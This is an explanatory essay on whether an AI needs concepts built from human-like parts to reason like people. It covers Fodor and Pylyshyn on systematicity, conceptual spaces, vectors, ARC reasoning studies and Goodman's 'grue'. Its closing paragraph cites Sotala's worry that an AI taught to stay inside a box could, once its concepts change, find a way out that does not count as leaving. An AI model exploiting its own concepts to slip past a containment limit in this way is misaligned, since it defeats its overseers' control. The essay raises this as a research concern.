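# Must an AI's Concepts Be Built from Human-Like Parts for It to Reason Like a Human?

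## Concepts, their parts, and what it means to reason like a human

People think by combining concepts. For example, the concepts of dogs, cats and chasing combine into the thought that dogs chase cats. Many researchers believe that concepts themselves have internal structure. On the oldest account, the concept of a bachelor consists of the simpler concepts unmarried and man. Current AI systems run on artificial neural networks, which acquire their internal states through training, and engineers don't design those states to match human ones. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether an AI needs concepts built the way human ones are, from similar parts, to reason as people do. Some of the disagreement arises because "parts" and "reason as people do" are vague.

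### Representations and concepts

A representation is an internal state of a mind or machine that stands for something and plays a role in processing. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben. Together, these two beliefs cause a third, that Dave is taller than Ben. Each belief is a physical state with physical effects, and the sequence amounts to reasoning because the first two beliefs cause one that follows from what they stand for.

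A concept is a representation of a category, property or relation (dog, honest, larger than) that a thinker can use in many different thoughts. By convention, capitals mark the concept, so DOG refers to the mental representation rather than the animals. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) asks his readers to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. They have never seen one, but they can imagine it by recombining concepts they already have. A mind can also detect a category without having a concept of it in this sense. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, English speakers hear a sharp difference between the sounds /r/ and /l/, and they can do so without being able to think about /r/ at all.

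Some philosophers treat concepts as abilities rather than mental representations. On this view, having the concept CAT means being able to tell cats from other things and draw sensible inferences about them, whatever internal processes make this possible. Critics reply that this doesn't explain how anyone can think an unlimited number of new thoughts. Most cognitive scientists work on the assumption that concepts are representations.

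### Constituents and components

A constituent is a part of a thought. DOG, CHASE and CAT are constituents of the thought that dogs chase cats, and they can be rearranged into the thought that cats chase dogs. A component is a part of a single concept, as UNMARRIED is a part of BACHELOR if the old account is right. "Human-like parts" may therefore mean constituents like ours or components like ours, and a machine could have one without the other. For example, it might combine DOG, CHASE and CAT as people do, even if its concept DOG consisted of statistical features that no person would recognise.

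Whether concepts break down into features is a separate question from whether thoughts have constituents. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that their opponents had confused the two. Some builders of neural networks represented a cup by a set of small features, such as "has a handle", which could make the networks seem to have structured representations. But the word "Mary" is literally part of the sentence "John loves Mary", whereas "has a handle" is related to CUP through meaning, in that whatever is a cup has a handle. A system could respect that relation using two symbols with no internal structure.

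A representation is compositional when the content of the whole depends on the contents of its parts and how they are arranged. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, use the example "the kitten sleeps quietly". One function takes the meanings of "the" and "kitten" and returns a meaning α, another takes the meanings of "sleeps" and "quietly" and returns β, and a third, f, combines these into the meaning of the sentence, f(α, β). Arrangement matters because an unordered set of DOG, CHASE and CAT would not specify who is chasing whom. Nefdt and Potts also point out that compositionality does not determine what the parts are. One analyst may treat "sleeps" as a single unit, and another may split it into "sleep" and the present tense. A machine could therefore be fully compositional and still use parts that are nothing like ours.

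Systematicity is the link between related abilities. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn contrast native speakers with someone who has memorised a phrase book. That person may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have such gaps, so Fodor and Pylyshyn argue that thoughts must have reusable constituents. Compositional structure would explain systematicity, but as Nefdt and Potts observe, the observations alone do not entail that thoughts have this structure.

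### What human concepts might be made of

Anyone who wants a machine to share our components needs to know what ours are, and here the experts are divided.

The classical answer is that a concept's components are defining features, each necessary and together sufficient. This answer is attractive because it uses the same components to explain how a child learns BACHELOR (by assembling them), applies it (by checking them off), and refers with it (to whatever satisfies them all). But hardly any definitions have survived scrutiny. Philosophers long took KNOWLEDGE to be justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier produced counterexamples in 1963, and philosophers have been looking for a replacement ever since. Definitions also don't explain why people are quicker to agree that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is.

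Prototype theorists start from that second fact. They hold that a concept's components are features its members typically have, and that a thing falls under the concept if it has enough of them. A penguin therefore counts as a bird, though an atypical one. This account explains quick judgments well but considered ones badly. If a surgeon alters a dog to look like a raccoon, comparison with the typical raccoon favours "raccoon", yet most people, including children, say it is still a dog. The altered dog is an edge case, which is a case unlike those from which the thinker learned the concept, or near the concept's boundary, where familiar examples do not settle how it applies.

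One explanation of the answer is that people hold something like a small theory of animals, in which a creature's hidden nature matters more than its looks. But if DOG gets its content from its place in such a theory, two people with different beliefs about dogs may not share the concept. A standard of sameness that strict would be little use for comparing people with machines, because people would fail it when compared with each other.

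Peter Gärdenfors (2004) offers a geometrical alternative in *Conceptual Spaces as a Framework for Knowledge Representation*. He builds concepts from "quality dimensions" such as temperature, weight, pitch and height. The dimensions of colour are hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation and brightness. Every shade is a point in this colour space, and the closer two points are, the more alike the shades seem, so orange is nearer to yellow than to blue. A concept such as BLUE is a region of the space. Douven and Gärdenfors acknowledge in *What Are Natural Concepts?* that it is still an open question which regions make natural human concepts.

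The dimensions have mixed origins. Some seem to be innate, or nearly so. Others are learned. Small children confuse the volume of a liquid with its height in the glass, and they learn to keep the two apart only at about five. Some dimensions come from culture (not every society treats time as a line), and others come from science, as when Newton separated mass from weight. If Gärdenfors is right about this, a physicist and a four-year-old do not have quite the same set of dimensions, and there is no single human set for a machine to copy.

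A more modest candidate is core knowledge, a handful of assumptions about objects, agents and number that appear very early. Infants in their first year track objects in ways that rely on such assumptions. These are plausible starting materials for human thought, but it is unclear whether they are concepts yet, and nobody supposes that a concept like CARBURETTOR is built from them alone.

Finally, conceptual atomists hold that most everyday concepts have no components. On this view, DOG means dog because of how it is connected to dogs in the world, and people readily infer UNMARRIED from BACHELOR even though it is not part of that concept. If the atomists are right, it is a mistake to demand human-like components, and the only remaining dispute is about constituents.

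The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the matter "unsettled" and describes a compromise in which one concept has several kinds of structure for different jobs, perhaps a prototype for fast sorting and a theory for careful judgment. That seems the most sensible reading of the evidence, because the typicality effects and the verdict on the altered dog are both robust, and neither prototypes nor theories alone explain both. On this view, "the same components as ours" covers more components than it first appears to.

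### How a neural network can hold a part that nobody sees

A neural network consists of many simple units. Each adds up the signals it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a number. The numbers from a group of units form an ordered list called a vector. The network usually represents a word or an image as a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries.

A single unit in a network doesn't necessarily represent a single concept, such as "animal" or "friendly". For example, a network could record an animal's size and friendliness with two units, where the first holds size plus friendliness and the second holds size minus friendliness. It would record a large, unfriendly animal with size 4 and friendliness 1 as (5, 3), and a small, friendly one with size 1 and friendliness 4 as (5, −3). The first unit is 5 for both animals, and neither unit holds the size. Half the sum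 of the two units gives the size exactly, but anyone who inspected the units one at a time would miss it.

Real networks spread information in much this way, over far more units. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argue that human concepts are vectors too, and that meaning lies in the relations among them. They describe how the psychologist Roger Shepard took people's ratings of how alike pairs of colours are and positioned the colours so that those rated more alike were closer together. The result was the familiar colour wheel, although no single coordinate means anything alone. In some language models, the step from "car" to "cars" is roughly the same as the step from "apple" to "apples", so a direction in the space represents the plural. Methods such as tensor product representations can also encode an entire structured thought in one vector.

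None of this shows that a given network has parts. A pattern spread over a thousand units may still be a single symbol with no constituents, as Fodor and Pylyshyn insisted. Even when a researcher can read a property off a network's vectors, the network may not use that property. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, treat this as a persistent weakness of such readings.

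### Three standards of human-like reasoning

To "reason like a human" can mean to reach the same conclusions as people, make the same errors, or extend what one has learned to new cases in the same way. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another. Getting right answers is not enough, since a pocket calculator does that too.

In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used 480 simpler puzzles of this type. OpenAI's o3, which has since been surpassed many times, solved 77.1% of them when it received the grids as numbers. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. Judged by its conclusions, o3 matched people when it worked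 from text, but it solved under 7% when given pictures and no programming tools.

Errors are more revealing than correct answers, since there are many ways to be wrong. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) collected 6,261 distinct wrong answers that people gave to ARC puzzles and searched for short programs that would produce exactly those answers. They succeeded for about half of the attempts, typically by changing two or three lines of the correct program. The faulty programs tended to be simpler than the correct ones, and some fitted only part of the evidence. AI reasoning models' errors showed the same tendencies.

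Work on other tasks points the same way. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that, on problems that call for the best explanation of some facts, people scored 82.5% on the items that the model DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on those it got wrong. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing one word of an everyday problem could help or hinder both people and language models. However, shared difficulty is weaker evidence than a shared mistake, because two solvers may find the same item hard for different reasons.

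Parts seem most likely to matter for the third standard, extension to new cases. In one of the puzzles that Beger and colleagues used, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid, and a human participant wrote down that rule. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest colours, sorted them by the code numbers that stood for them, and chose the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the code numbers are arbitrary, and with a different numbering the same rule could pick the wrong colour, while the human rule would still work. The researchers found such unintended rules considerably more often in models than in people. Their evidence is indirect because it relies on the models' written descriptions of their own rules, though the written rule agreed with the model's answer in over 90% of the cases they checked.

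People can also settle on an unintended rule that fits the examples. Among the human errors that LeGris and colleagues could reproduce, 1.7% matched a program that fitted every example but still gave a different answer on the test grid. Those solvers arguably made no mistake, because the examples permitted two rules that disagreed on the test grid.

### Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

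The distinction between what a system does and how it does it also applies to systematicity. A system's behaviour is systematic if, whenever it can handle "the octopus ate the fish", it can also handle "the fish ate the octopus". Its representations are systematic if the internal states it uses to handle the two sentences are arrangements of the same constituents. Vegner and colleagues observe that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, while most tests of AI systems since then have examined only behaviour.

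Behaviour can suggest a concept that is absent or hide one that is present. In a classic experiment, an animal sees two matching shapes and must then choose another matching pair over a mismatched one. Some animals that succeeded turned out to be responding to how much variety the display contained, rather than to the relation SAME. Conversely, a child who ignores a hidden toy may know where it is and not care. A fair test of systematic language use would present words in grammatical positions they never occupied during training. Outsiders cannot check whether a test of a large commercial model meets this condition, because they do not know what the training text contained. Researchers are therefore interested in looking inside the network, despite the difficulties with reading vectors.

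### The question divided

These distinctions divide the original question into three. Does human-like reasoning require concepts made of parts? If so, must they be the same parts that people use? And when a machine's parts differ from ours, does the difference ever affect its conclusions?

There are four positions on these questions. Defenders of structured thought hold that a human-like reasoner needs concepts built from reusable parts, whatever those parts are. Others add that the parts must resemble ours, because a machine that divides up the world differently will eventually generalise differently. A third group accepts any mechanism that produces human-like reasoning. A fourth holds that capable learners will develop similar parts anyway, because they all learn from the same world.

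## The argument that human-like reasoning needs thoughts built from reusable parts

In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known case for reusable parts. They were arguing against connectionism, a movement that proposed neural networks, the ancestors of today's AI systems, as models of the human mind. They defended the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thoughts are something like sentences in the head, though not necessarily in English. These sentences consist of parts in a grammatical arrangement, and mental processes respond to that arrangement. The parts are constituents such as JOHN and LOVES, not components of a single concept.

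Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human thought is productive, systematic and inferentially coherent.
2. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. The best explanation is that the same constituents recur across many thoughts, and that mental operations respond to their arrangement.
4. So human thoughts have reusable constituents.

### Reasoning by form alone

Anyone who believes that it is raining and that the shops are shut can conclude that it is raining. Logicians write this pattern as "P and Q, therefore P". Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a machine that writes sentences on a tape and follows one rule: whenever a sentence of the form P&Q appears, write P. Given "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)", the machine writes "(A or B or C)", even if that sentence has never appeared before. The machine needs no access to what the letters stand for, yet its conclusion is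 true whenever its premise is.

A simple network could instead have one node for A&B, one for A and one for B. Exciting the A&B node excites the other two, so the network also gets from A&B to A. But "A&B" is only the designer's label for the node, and nothing inside the node stands for A. Shuffling the labels would not change how the network runs, whereas the tape machine behaves differently when its symbols change. The network would also need new nodes and connections to get from C&D to C.

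Human-like reasoning also requires mental processes that use the structure of thoughts. A mind could have structured thoughts and still move between them only by association, with one idea calling up another because the two have often occurred together. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase, a theorist who accepts structured thoughts but explains thinking by association has "the can but not the opener", because association ignores the structure.

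### The facts that constituents would explain

Productivity is the ability to produce and understand new thoughts without limit. There seems to be no longest sentence, since one like "This is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" can always be extended. A finite brain could do this by building thoughts from a limited stock of parts. Connectionists objected that people soon get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limits of memory and attention, since extra time or a pencil and paper often helps. But their answer assumes that human ability is unlimited in principle, which nobody can observe, and they chose not to rest their case on that assumption.

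Systematicity requires no such idealisation. Nobody has a mind made up only of unrelated thoughts. Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that most animals are systematic too. If they weren't, there would be animals that could learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but could never learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

Building thoughts from reusable parts would explain why a thinker who can form one thought can usually form closely related ones. Aizawa (2020), in *Some theoretical and empirical background to Fodor's systematicity arguments*, illustrates this with an imaginary agent whose only symbols are the four suits of a pack of cards. Hearts means that John loves Mary, and clubs means that Mary loves John. The agent can lose hearts and still have clubs, and there is no reason to expect an agent with one to have the other. An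 agent that builds both thoughts from the concepts JOHN, LOVES and MARY loses both if it loses MARY, and if it can form either thought, it has everything it needs to form the other.

The parts must also keep the same meaning from one thought to the next. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" refers to the same relation in both premises. Some connectionists suggested that a concept's meaning is only similar across contexts. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that nobody had specified a kind of similarity that would keep such inferences valid.

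Inferential coherence is systematicity in reasoning. Anyone who infers that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" and from "John, Mary, Susan and Sally went to the store" also infers it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store". This is what one would expect if all three inferences use one rule that detaches a constituent. A designer could easily wire a network of unstructured nodes to handle two and four names but not three, or to simplify only premises acquired on a particular day of the week.

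The designer could also avoid gaps by adding a node for "the girl loves John" whenever there is one for "John loves the girl". Fodor and Pylyshyn accept this but deny that it explains anything. A theory has to include the mechanism that makes minds systematic, and they knew of only one, which was constituents together with operations that respond to how those constituents are arranged.

### The dilemma for neural networks

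Critics and defenders of the argument often present its conclusion as a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* states clearly. A network that can't explain the systematicity of thought is not an adequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language of thought. The second kind of network describes the hardware that the symbols run on. A conventional computer is also a network of elements that pass signals to each other, but a programmer who wants to know how it reasons looks at the symbols.

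The dilemma is a bigger problem for connectionist psychology than for AI, because an engineer may be quite happy to learn that a network has become a symbol system. Both halves of the dilemma support the view that systematic reasoning needs constituents, since the network either lacks them and fails or has them and succeeds.

Some connectionists tried to do without structure by representing a thought as a set of features. The thought that John loves Mary would be the set {John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient}, where the agent is the one who loves and the patient is the one who is loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that this fails when someone thinks that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. The set contains two agents, two patients, loving and hating, and it is the same set for someone who thinks that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. A designer could add more specific features, such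 as being the agent who loves Mary, but the system would then need about as many basic features as a language has sentences, and would lose the advantage of building thoughts from reusable parts.

This is a good objection to feature sets, but networks have other options. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the argument assumes connectionists reject structured representations, when many had been trying to build them. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, thought the argument works against networks in which each representation is a single node, but has a gap when representations are patterns of activity across many nodes, as they are in most interesting networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend their argument to these networks in one sentence of a footnote. Because patterns can overlap, two thoughts may use the same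 nodes, so we can't assume the thoughts are unconnected.

Lormand nevertheless accepted their conclusion, because he believed that the networks offered as counterexamples contained structured symbols. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists half a dozen attempts to meet the challenge and finds it still generally unclear whether any had succeeded.

### The modern case: vision, infants and invented concepts

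The most thorough recent defence puts little weight on systematicity. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, describe a language of thought by six properties:

- Discrete constituents: one can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave "pink" intact. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch shows both the colour and the shape.
- Role-filler independence: JOHN is the same symbol whether John loves or is loved, and the role of lover is the same whoever fills it.
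- Predicate-argument structure: the representation applies a predicate to a subject, as "Mary is tall" does, and so can be true or false.
- Logical operators: there are symbols for NOT, AND, OR and IF.
- Inferential promiscuity: reasoning can use the representation automatically, without help from a natural language.
- Abstract content: a symbol can stand for bottles without specifying a shape or a colour.

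They don't treat the six properties as a strict definition, and they allow that minds also use images, maps and associations. They argue that the properties turn up together. If there were no language of thought, evidence that a representation has separable parts would be no reason to expect it to have abstract content too. They therefore look for these properties where language seems least likely to be involved.

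When people watch moving objects, the visual system keeps a running record of each one, which psychologists call an object file. Viewers often remember a feature of one object as belonging to another. In one tracking experiment, a numeral that had appeared on one object could end up in the record of a different object if the two came too close together. Viewers can also forget an object's colour entirely and still track it. These errors make sense if the record has separate parts for the object and for each of its features, so that a part can drop out or move. If the record worked like a photograph, one would expect the whole image to blur instead.

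Relations between objects seem to be separable from the objects themselves, too. Hafri and colleagues asked people to look for pictures of a particular arrangement, such as a phone in a cup. People were more likely to respond by mistake to an egg in a pan than to a book on a table. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues consider this about as clear a demonstration of role-filler independence as anyone could expect, because containment influenced people's responses regardless of what contained what.

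Infants show signs of representing objects abstractly before they can speak. Pomiechowska and Gliga recorded infants' brain activity while an object changed into another from either the same category or a different one. With a familiar category such as bottles, a signal linked to sustained attention grew only when the category changed. With an unfamiliar category such as staplers, the signal was equally strong for both kinds of change. The infants seem to have remembered that there was a bottle after forgetting what it looked like.

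Another experiment concerns reasoning more directly. Steven Piantadosi, who has since argued that concepts are vectors, and his colleagues taught people invented concepts, such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. They then compared people's learning with that of many computer models. Models that classified things by their similarity to remembered examples did poorly. Models with built-in symbols for "and", "or", "not" and "if" did much better, and those that also had symbols like "all" and "some" did better still.

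There is good evidence that human minds represent objects separately from their features, and relations separately from the things they relate. It is less clear that the six properties always occur together. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues know of no research on whether object files contain logical operators, and they leave open whether all the structures they describe are fully systematic. The experiments show what the representations do, but not what they are physically like. A network that stored features in overlapping patterns, and sometimes retrieved them wrongly, might swap features as people do. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that the usual techniques for combining vectors, including Paul Smolensky's tensor products, don't preserve the identity of the original elements. That reply raises the question of what it takes for a thought to have a part, which their opponents have discussed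 at length.

### How systematic are people, and how systematic are symbols?

Other critics reject the first premise. Aizawa notes that some have called the systematicity of thought a myth or a hoax, because Fodor tended to support it with everyday examples instead of citing research. Even the everyday examples have exceptions. Someone who knows the words "kicked" and "bucket" may not understand the sentence "A man kicked the bucket."

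Fodor answered that "just a little systematicity" would be a problem for his opponents, because their theories were compatible with thought having none. Aizawa suggests that the challenge is to explain why thought is as systematic as it is, not why it is perfectly systematic. This seems right as a reply to the critics, but it is awkward for anyone who wants a machine to reason like a human. If human thought has gaps, the machine should have similar gaps, and one that applied every rule to every case would be too systematic.

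He had earlier raised the more serious difficulty that a symbol system can lack systematicity too. Imagine an inner language whose grammar allows JOHN only at the beginning of a sentence and MARY only at the end. The meanings of its sentences depend on their constituents, but it can form JOHN LOVES MARY and not MARY LOVES JOHN. To exclude such languages, a defender must assume that any name can go in either position, which the use of symbols doesn't guarantee. If defenders may add an assumption to get the right result, connectionists can reasonably ask to do the same, perhaps by assuming that learning favours systematic networks.

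The defenders' best answer appeals to the fact that when the ability to think one thought depends on the ability to think another, the two thoughts are also about the same things. In principle, there could be a mind in which the ability to think that John loves Mary depended on the ability to think that the cat is on the mat, but nobody has such a mind. As Aizawa explains, if some thoughts depend on each other because they share constituents, it follows without any further assumption that they are related in meaning. A theory with unstructured symbols needs one assumption to explain the dependence and another to explain the relation in meaning. This gives theories with constituents an advantage, though a smaller one than the original argument was meant to establish.

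Some philosophers think we don't need to explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. On their view, a state that could occur in someone unable to think the second thought would not count as the first. Lormand responds by inventing the word "pseudothought" for a state that is just like a thought except that it lacks the right relations to other thoughts. We can then ask why people have so many thoughts and no pseudothoughts, and redefining "thought" doesn't answer that.

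He also considers whether evolution could explain systematicity. An insect might be born with exactly four thoughts, about warm food, cold food, warm water and cold water, because natural selection gave it all four. Humans have far more thoughts, and these vary from person to person, so evolution can't have supplied them one by one. It could have supplied a mechanism for building them, but then that mechanism, rather than evolution, would explain systematicity.

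### Parts that can be recovered without being present

Fodor and Pylyshyn assume that a structured thought physically contains its parts, as the written formula "P&Q" contains a "P". Van Gelder (1989) challenges this assumption in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*. He calls such representations concatenative and argues that a scheme can instead be functionally compositional. This requires general and reliable procedures for building a whole from its parts and for recovering the parts from the whole, but the whole doesn't have to physically contain them.

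His example uses the logician Kurt Gödel's method of turning logical formulas into numbers. If "not" has the number 3 and P has the number 5, then "not P" has the number 2³ × 3⁵, or 1944. The numeral 1944 contains no 3 or 5, but factoring it into primes gives three twos and five threes, which is enough to recover "not" and P in the right order.

Rules can also operate on such numbers. Suppose a similar code stores "P and Q" as 2 to the power of P's number times 3 to the power of Q's. If P is 5 and Q is 4, the result is 2592. To infer P, a machine can halve the number until the result is odd and count the steps. Halving 2592 gives 1296, 648, 324, 162 and then 81, which takes five steps, and 5 is P's number. This procedure works for any P and Q. It again carries out the inference "P and Q, therefore P" and depends only on form, although 2592 contains no symbol for P.

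Networks can do something similar with patterns of activity. Van Gelder describes a network by Jordan Pollack that packs a sequence of items into a single pattern and later unpacks them in order, though nothing in the pattern corresponds to any one item. He argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn overlooked such representations when they assumed that a representation without symbolic parts has no structure. These patterns do have structure, and patterns for grammatically similar sentences tend to lie close together. A process that responded to this structure could in principle be systematic. Van Gelder admits that connectionists had scarcely begun to design such processes, and that the best argument for the symbolic view was that they might never succeed on a human scale.

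Defenders have two answers. The first is that Fodor and Pylyshyn require the physical counterparts of the symbols to cause the system's behavior, and a symbol that is not there can't cause anything. In the halving example, 5 appears only when the counting is over. Van Gelder can reply that the structure of the whole number is there from the start and determines how many steps there will be. The second answer is to accept these representations as a new kind of language of thought. Lormand does this, arguing that tensor products, on careful analysis, have syntactic structure.

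The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether a machine needs reusable constituents. Both hold that the system must keep track of who loves whom, and that its operations must depend on this. Van Gelder shows that constituents can take unfamiliar forms, so a researcher who finds nothing resembling a symbol in a network shouldn't conclude that the network has no constituents. He doesn't show that a system could reason as people do without constituents.

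### The best explanation and the only explanation

Constituents could be the best explanation of human systematicity without being necessary for it, since a better explanation may yet be found. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept this, and chose their title to distance themselves from the older slogan that the language of thought was the "only game in town".

It is also hard to infer from behaviour that thoughts are built from parts. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, explain why with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans. Its ten names and ten predicates make a hundred sentences. One speaker might know what the twenty words mean and how to combine them, while another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Within the language, they behave identically. Evans proposed to tell them apart by introducing a new name in a single sentence,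 such as "z is F". The first speaker should then understand "z is G", and the second should not. Passing this test is evidence of parts, but it doesn't rule out some other mechanism that also extends to new names.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were explaining human minds. Extending their argument to AI requires the further assumption that only constituents could make a machine systematic. In 1988 they could point out that nobody had described an alternative. That is harder to maintain now that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni have trained an ordinary network to combine newly taught words about as systematically as people do. Nobody built constituents into the network, although it may have developed them during training. Vegner and colleagues observe that a model with systematic behaviour but no systematic representations would overcome the 1988 challenge. Until someone finds such a model, systematic behaviour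 on a fair test is a good reason to expect that a machine has constituents, but it doesn't prove that it does.

### Constituents without components

If the argument succeeds, it shows that thoughts have reusable parts, but not which parts. Suppose a machine lacked the concept DOG but had a symbol for some category that no person has ever used. If it could think that one of these things chased a cat, it could also think that a cat chased one of them, and its rule for "P and Q, therefore P" would still work. Similarly, the models that learned the meaning of "wudsy" provide evidence for logical symbols such as "or", but the researchers had to supply basic properties such as colour and height before the models could learn anything.

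The argument also doesn't imply that concepts have components. Fodor and Pylyshyn remark that systematicity belongs to a language's grammar, not its vocabulary. People can learn the word "cat" without knowing what "deciduous conifer" means, and nobody finds this puzzling. How people combine the concepts they have does need explaining, but a concept can be combined with others whether or not it has internal structure.

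Fodor himself held that most concepts expressed by a single word have no components, a view called conceptual atomism. He denied that concepts are definitions, and he argued that they can't be prototypes either, because prototypes don't combine the way constituents must. A goldfish is a typical pet fish but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish, so nobody could work out the prototype of a pet fish from the prototypes of a pet and a fish. One can accept everything in the 1988 paper and still deny that the human concept DOG has any components for a machine to share. The paper therefore doesn't establish that a machine's concepts must resemble ours in internal structure, and those who think so need a different argument.

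## The argument that the parts themselves must resemble human ones

A machine could have reusable constituents, combine them as freely as people do, and still have concepts with unfamiliar components. Some philosophers and AI researchers think such a machine would eventually stop reasoning like a human, even if it had agreed with people about every example it had ever seen. "Parts" in this argument means components, the basic features and dimensions that a learner uses to compare things and form new concepts. The argument has four steps:

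1. Any finite set of examples fits many concepts, and these disagree about cases outside the set.
2. A learner has to settle on one of them, and it settles on the one that is simplest in its own basic vocabulary.
3. A concept that is simple in one vocabulary can be complicated in another.
4. So two learners with different basic parts can agree on all the examples and then extend the concept differently. They will diverge first where examples are sparse, because elsewhere the examples would have corrected one of them.

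### More than one concept fits the examples

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean a rabbit, an undetached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing again doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use the example in *Concept Alignment* to argue that an AI's fluent English doesn't show that it means what we mean by the words. They also mention an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to snow, because there was snow behind the wolves in its training pictures. That mistake is easier to fix than a misreading of "gavagai", since a few pictures of wolves on grass would expose it.

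*Concept Safety* (Sotala, 2015) quotes Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on why people seldom misunderstand each other badly. They were considering how to teach an AI by telling it which actions were good and bad. Most people learn from such feedback how to behave in general, they observe, but people also share a genetic design. A child may grasp the idea of sharing partly because evolution disposed humans to return favours. An AI without that disposition might learn something else from the same praise. This explanation is plausible, though they offer it as a worry rather than a finding.

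### Green and grue

The best-known demonstration that simplicity depends on vocabulary comes from the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a cut-off date, say 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But an emerald that a miner digs up in 2051 should be green according to the first generalisation and blue according to the second.

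Most people object that "grue" is an artificial concept, cobbled together from two colours and a date. Goodman's answer was to define a companion term. A thing is bleen if someone examines it before 2050 and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could then make the same complaint about our words:

| Concept | For a learner who starts with GREEN and BLUE | For a learner who starts with GRUE and BLEEN |
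|---|---|---|
| GREEN | basic | grue if examined before 2050, otherwise bleen |
| GRUE | green if examined before 2050, otherwise blue | basic |

The definitions are mirror images, so neither concept is simpler in itself. Banning concepts that mention a time doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* points out that occurring within 30 milliseconds of the big bang is a respectable concept in cosmology.

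Goodman concluded that "green" is better than "grue" for making predictions only because people have used it successfully for that purpose many times before. If he was right, a machine with a different history might have different habits of prediction, and no rule of logic would show that it was mistaken.

Others think the two vocabularies are not on a par. *The New Riddle of Induction*, a forum essay, argues that a neutral perspective on colour exists, even though nobody can be certain of occupying it. There is a physical reason to agree. A light sensor can separate green things from blue ones without a clock, whereas a device that separates grue from bleen needs one. A stubborn speaker of Grue could redescribe the sensor as one that changes its behaviour in 2050, so the logical puzzle remains. But the need for a clock makes it unlikely that any machine with a camera will start from GRUE.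 Any unfamiliar components in AI systems will probably be less bizarre than this and harder to notice.

### A forbidden rectangle in three dimensions

Sotala gives a more realistic example, in which a learner acquires a dimension that was missing when it learned the concept. He imagines that the inhabitants of Flatland, a two-dimensional world, have marked out a rectangle as forbidden. They then discover height, which raises the question of whether the rectangle's walls go up forever or it has a roof.

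Suppose the rectangle covers every point where x is between 0 and 4 and y is between 0 and 3. The Flatlanders have learned that (2, 1) is forbidden and that (6, 1) and (2, 5) are allowed. If we add height as a third coordinate, z, these examples all lie at z = 0. If the walls go up forever, the point (2, 1, 5) is forbidden. If there is a roof at height 2, (2, 1, 5) is allowed but (2, 1, 1) is still forbidden. If the rule covers only the ground, both points are allowed. All three rules agree at z = 0, so no number of examples from Flatland can show which one is right.

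A learner that prefers simple rules would probably extend the walls upward forever, since that takes only the original four numbers and a roof takes a fifth. But the resulting shape depends on the learner's dimensions. Another learner might replace x with u, which equals x plus z, as a basic dimension. On the ground z is 0, so u equals x, and the rule "u between 0 and 4, y between 0 and 3" fits every example. This rule is just as short, but it describes a column that leans as it rises. At (2, 1, 5) u is 7, so the second learner forbids a point that the first allows. At (−3, 1, 5) u is 2, so the second learner allows a point that the first forbids. Each learner has applied its own rule correctly, and someone who tested them only at ground level would conclude that they had the same concept.

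Sotala is concerned about an AI that has learned to stay inside a box. If it later came to understand quantum mechanics, it might find a way out that didn't count as leaving under its new concepts.

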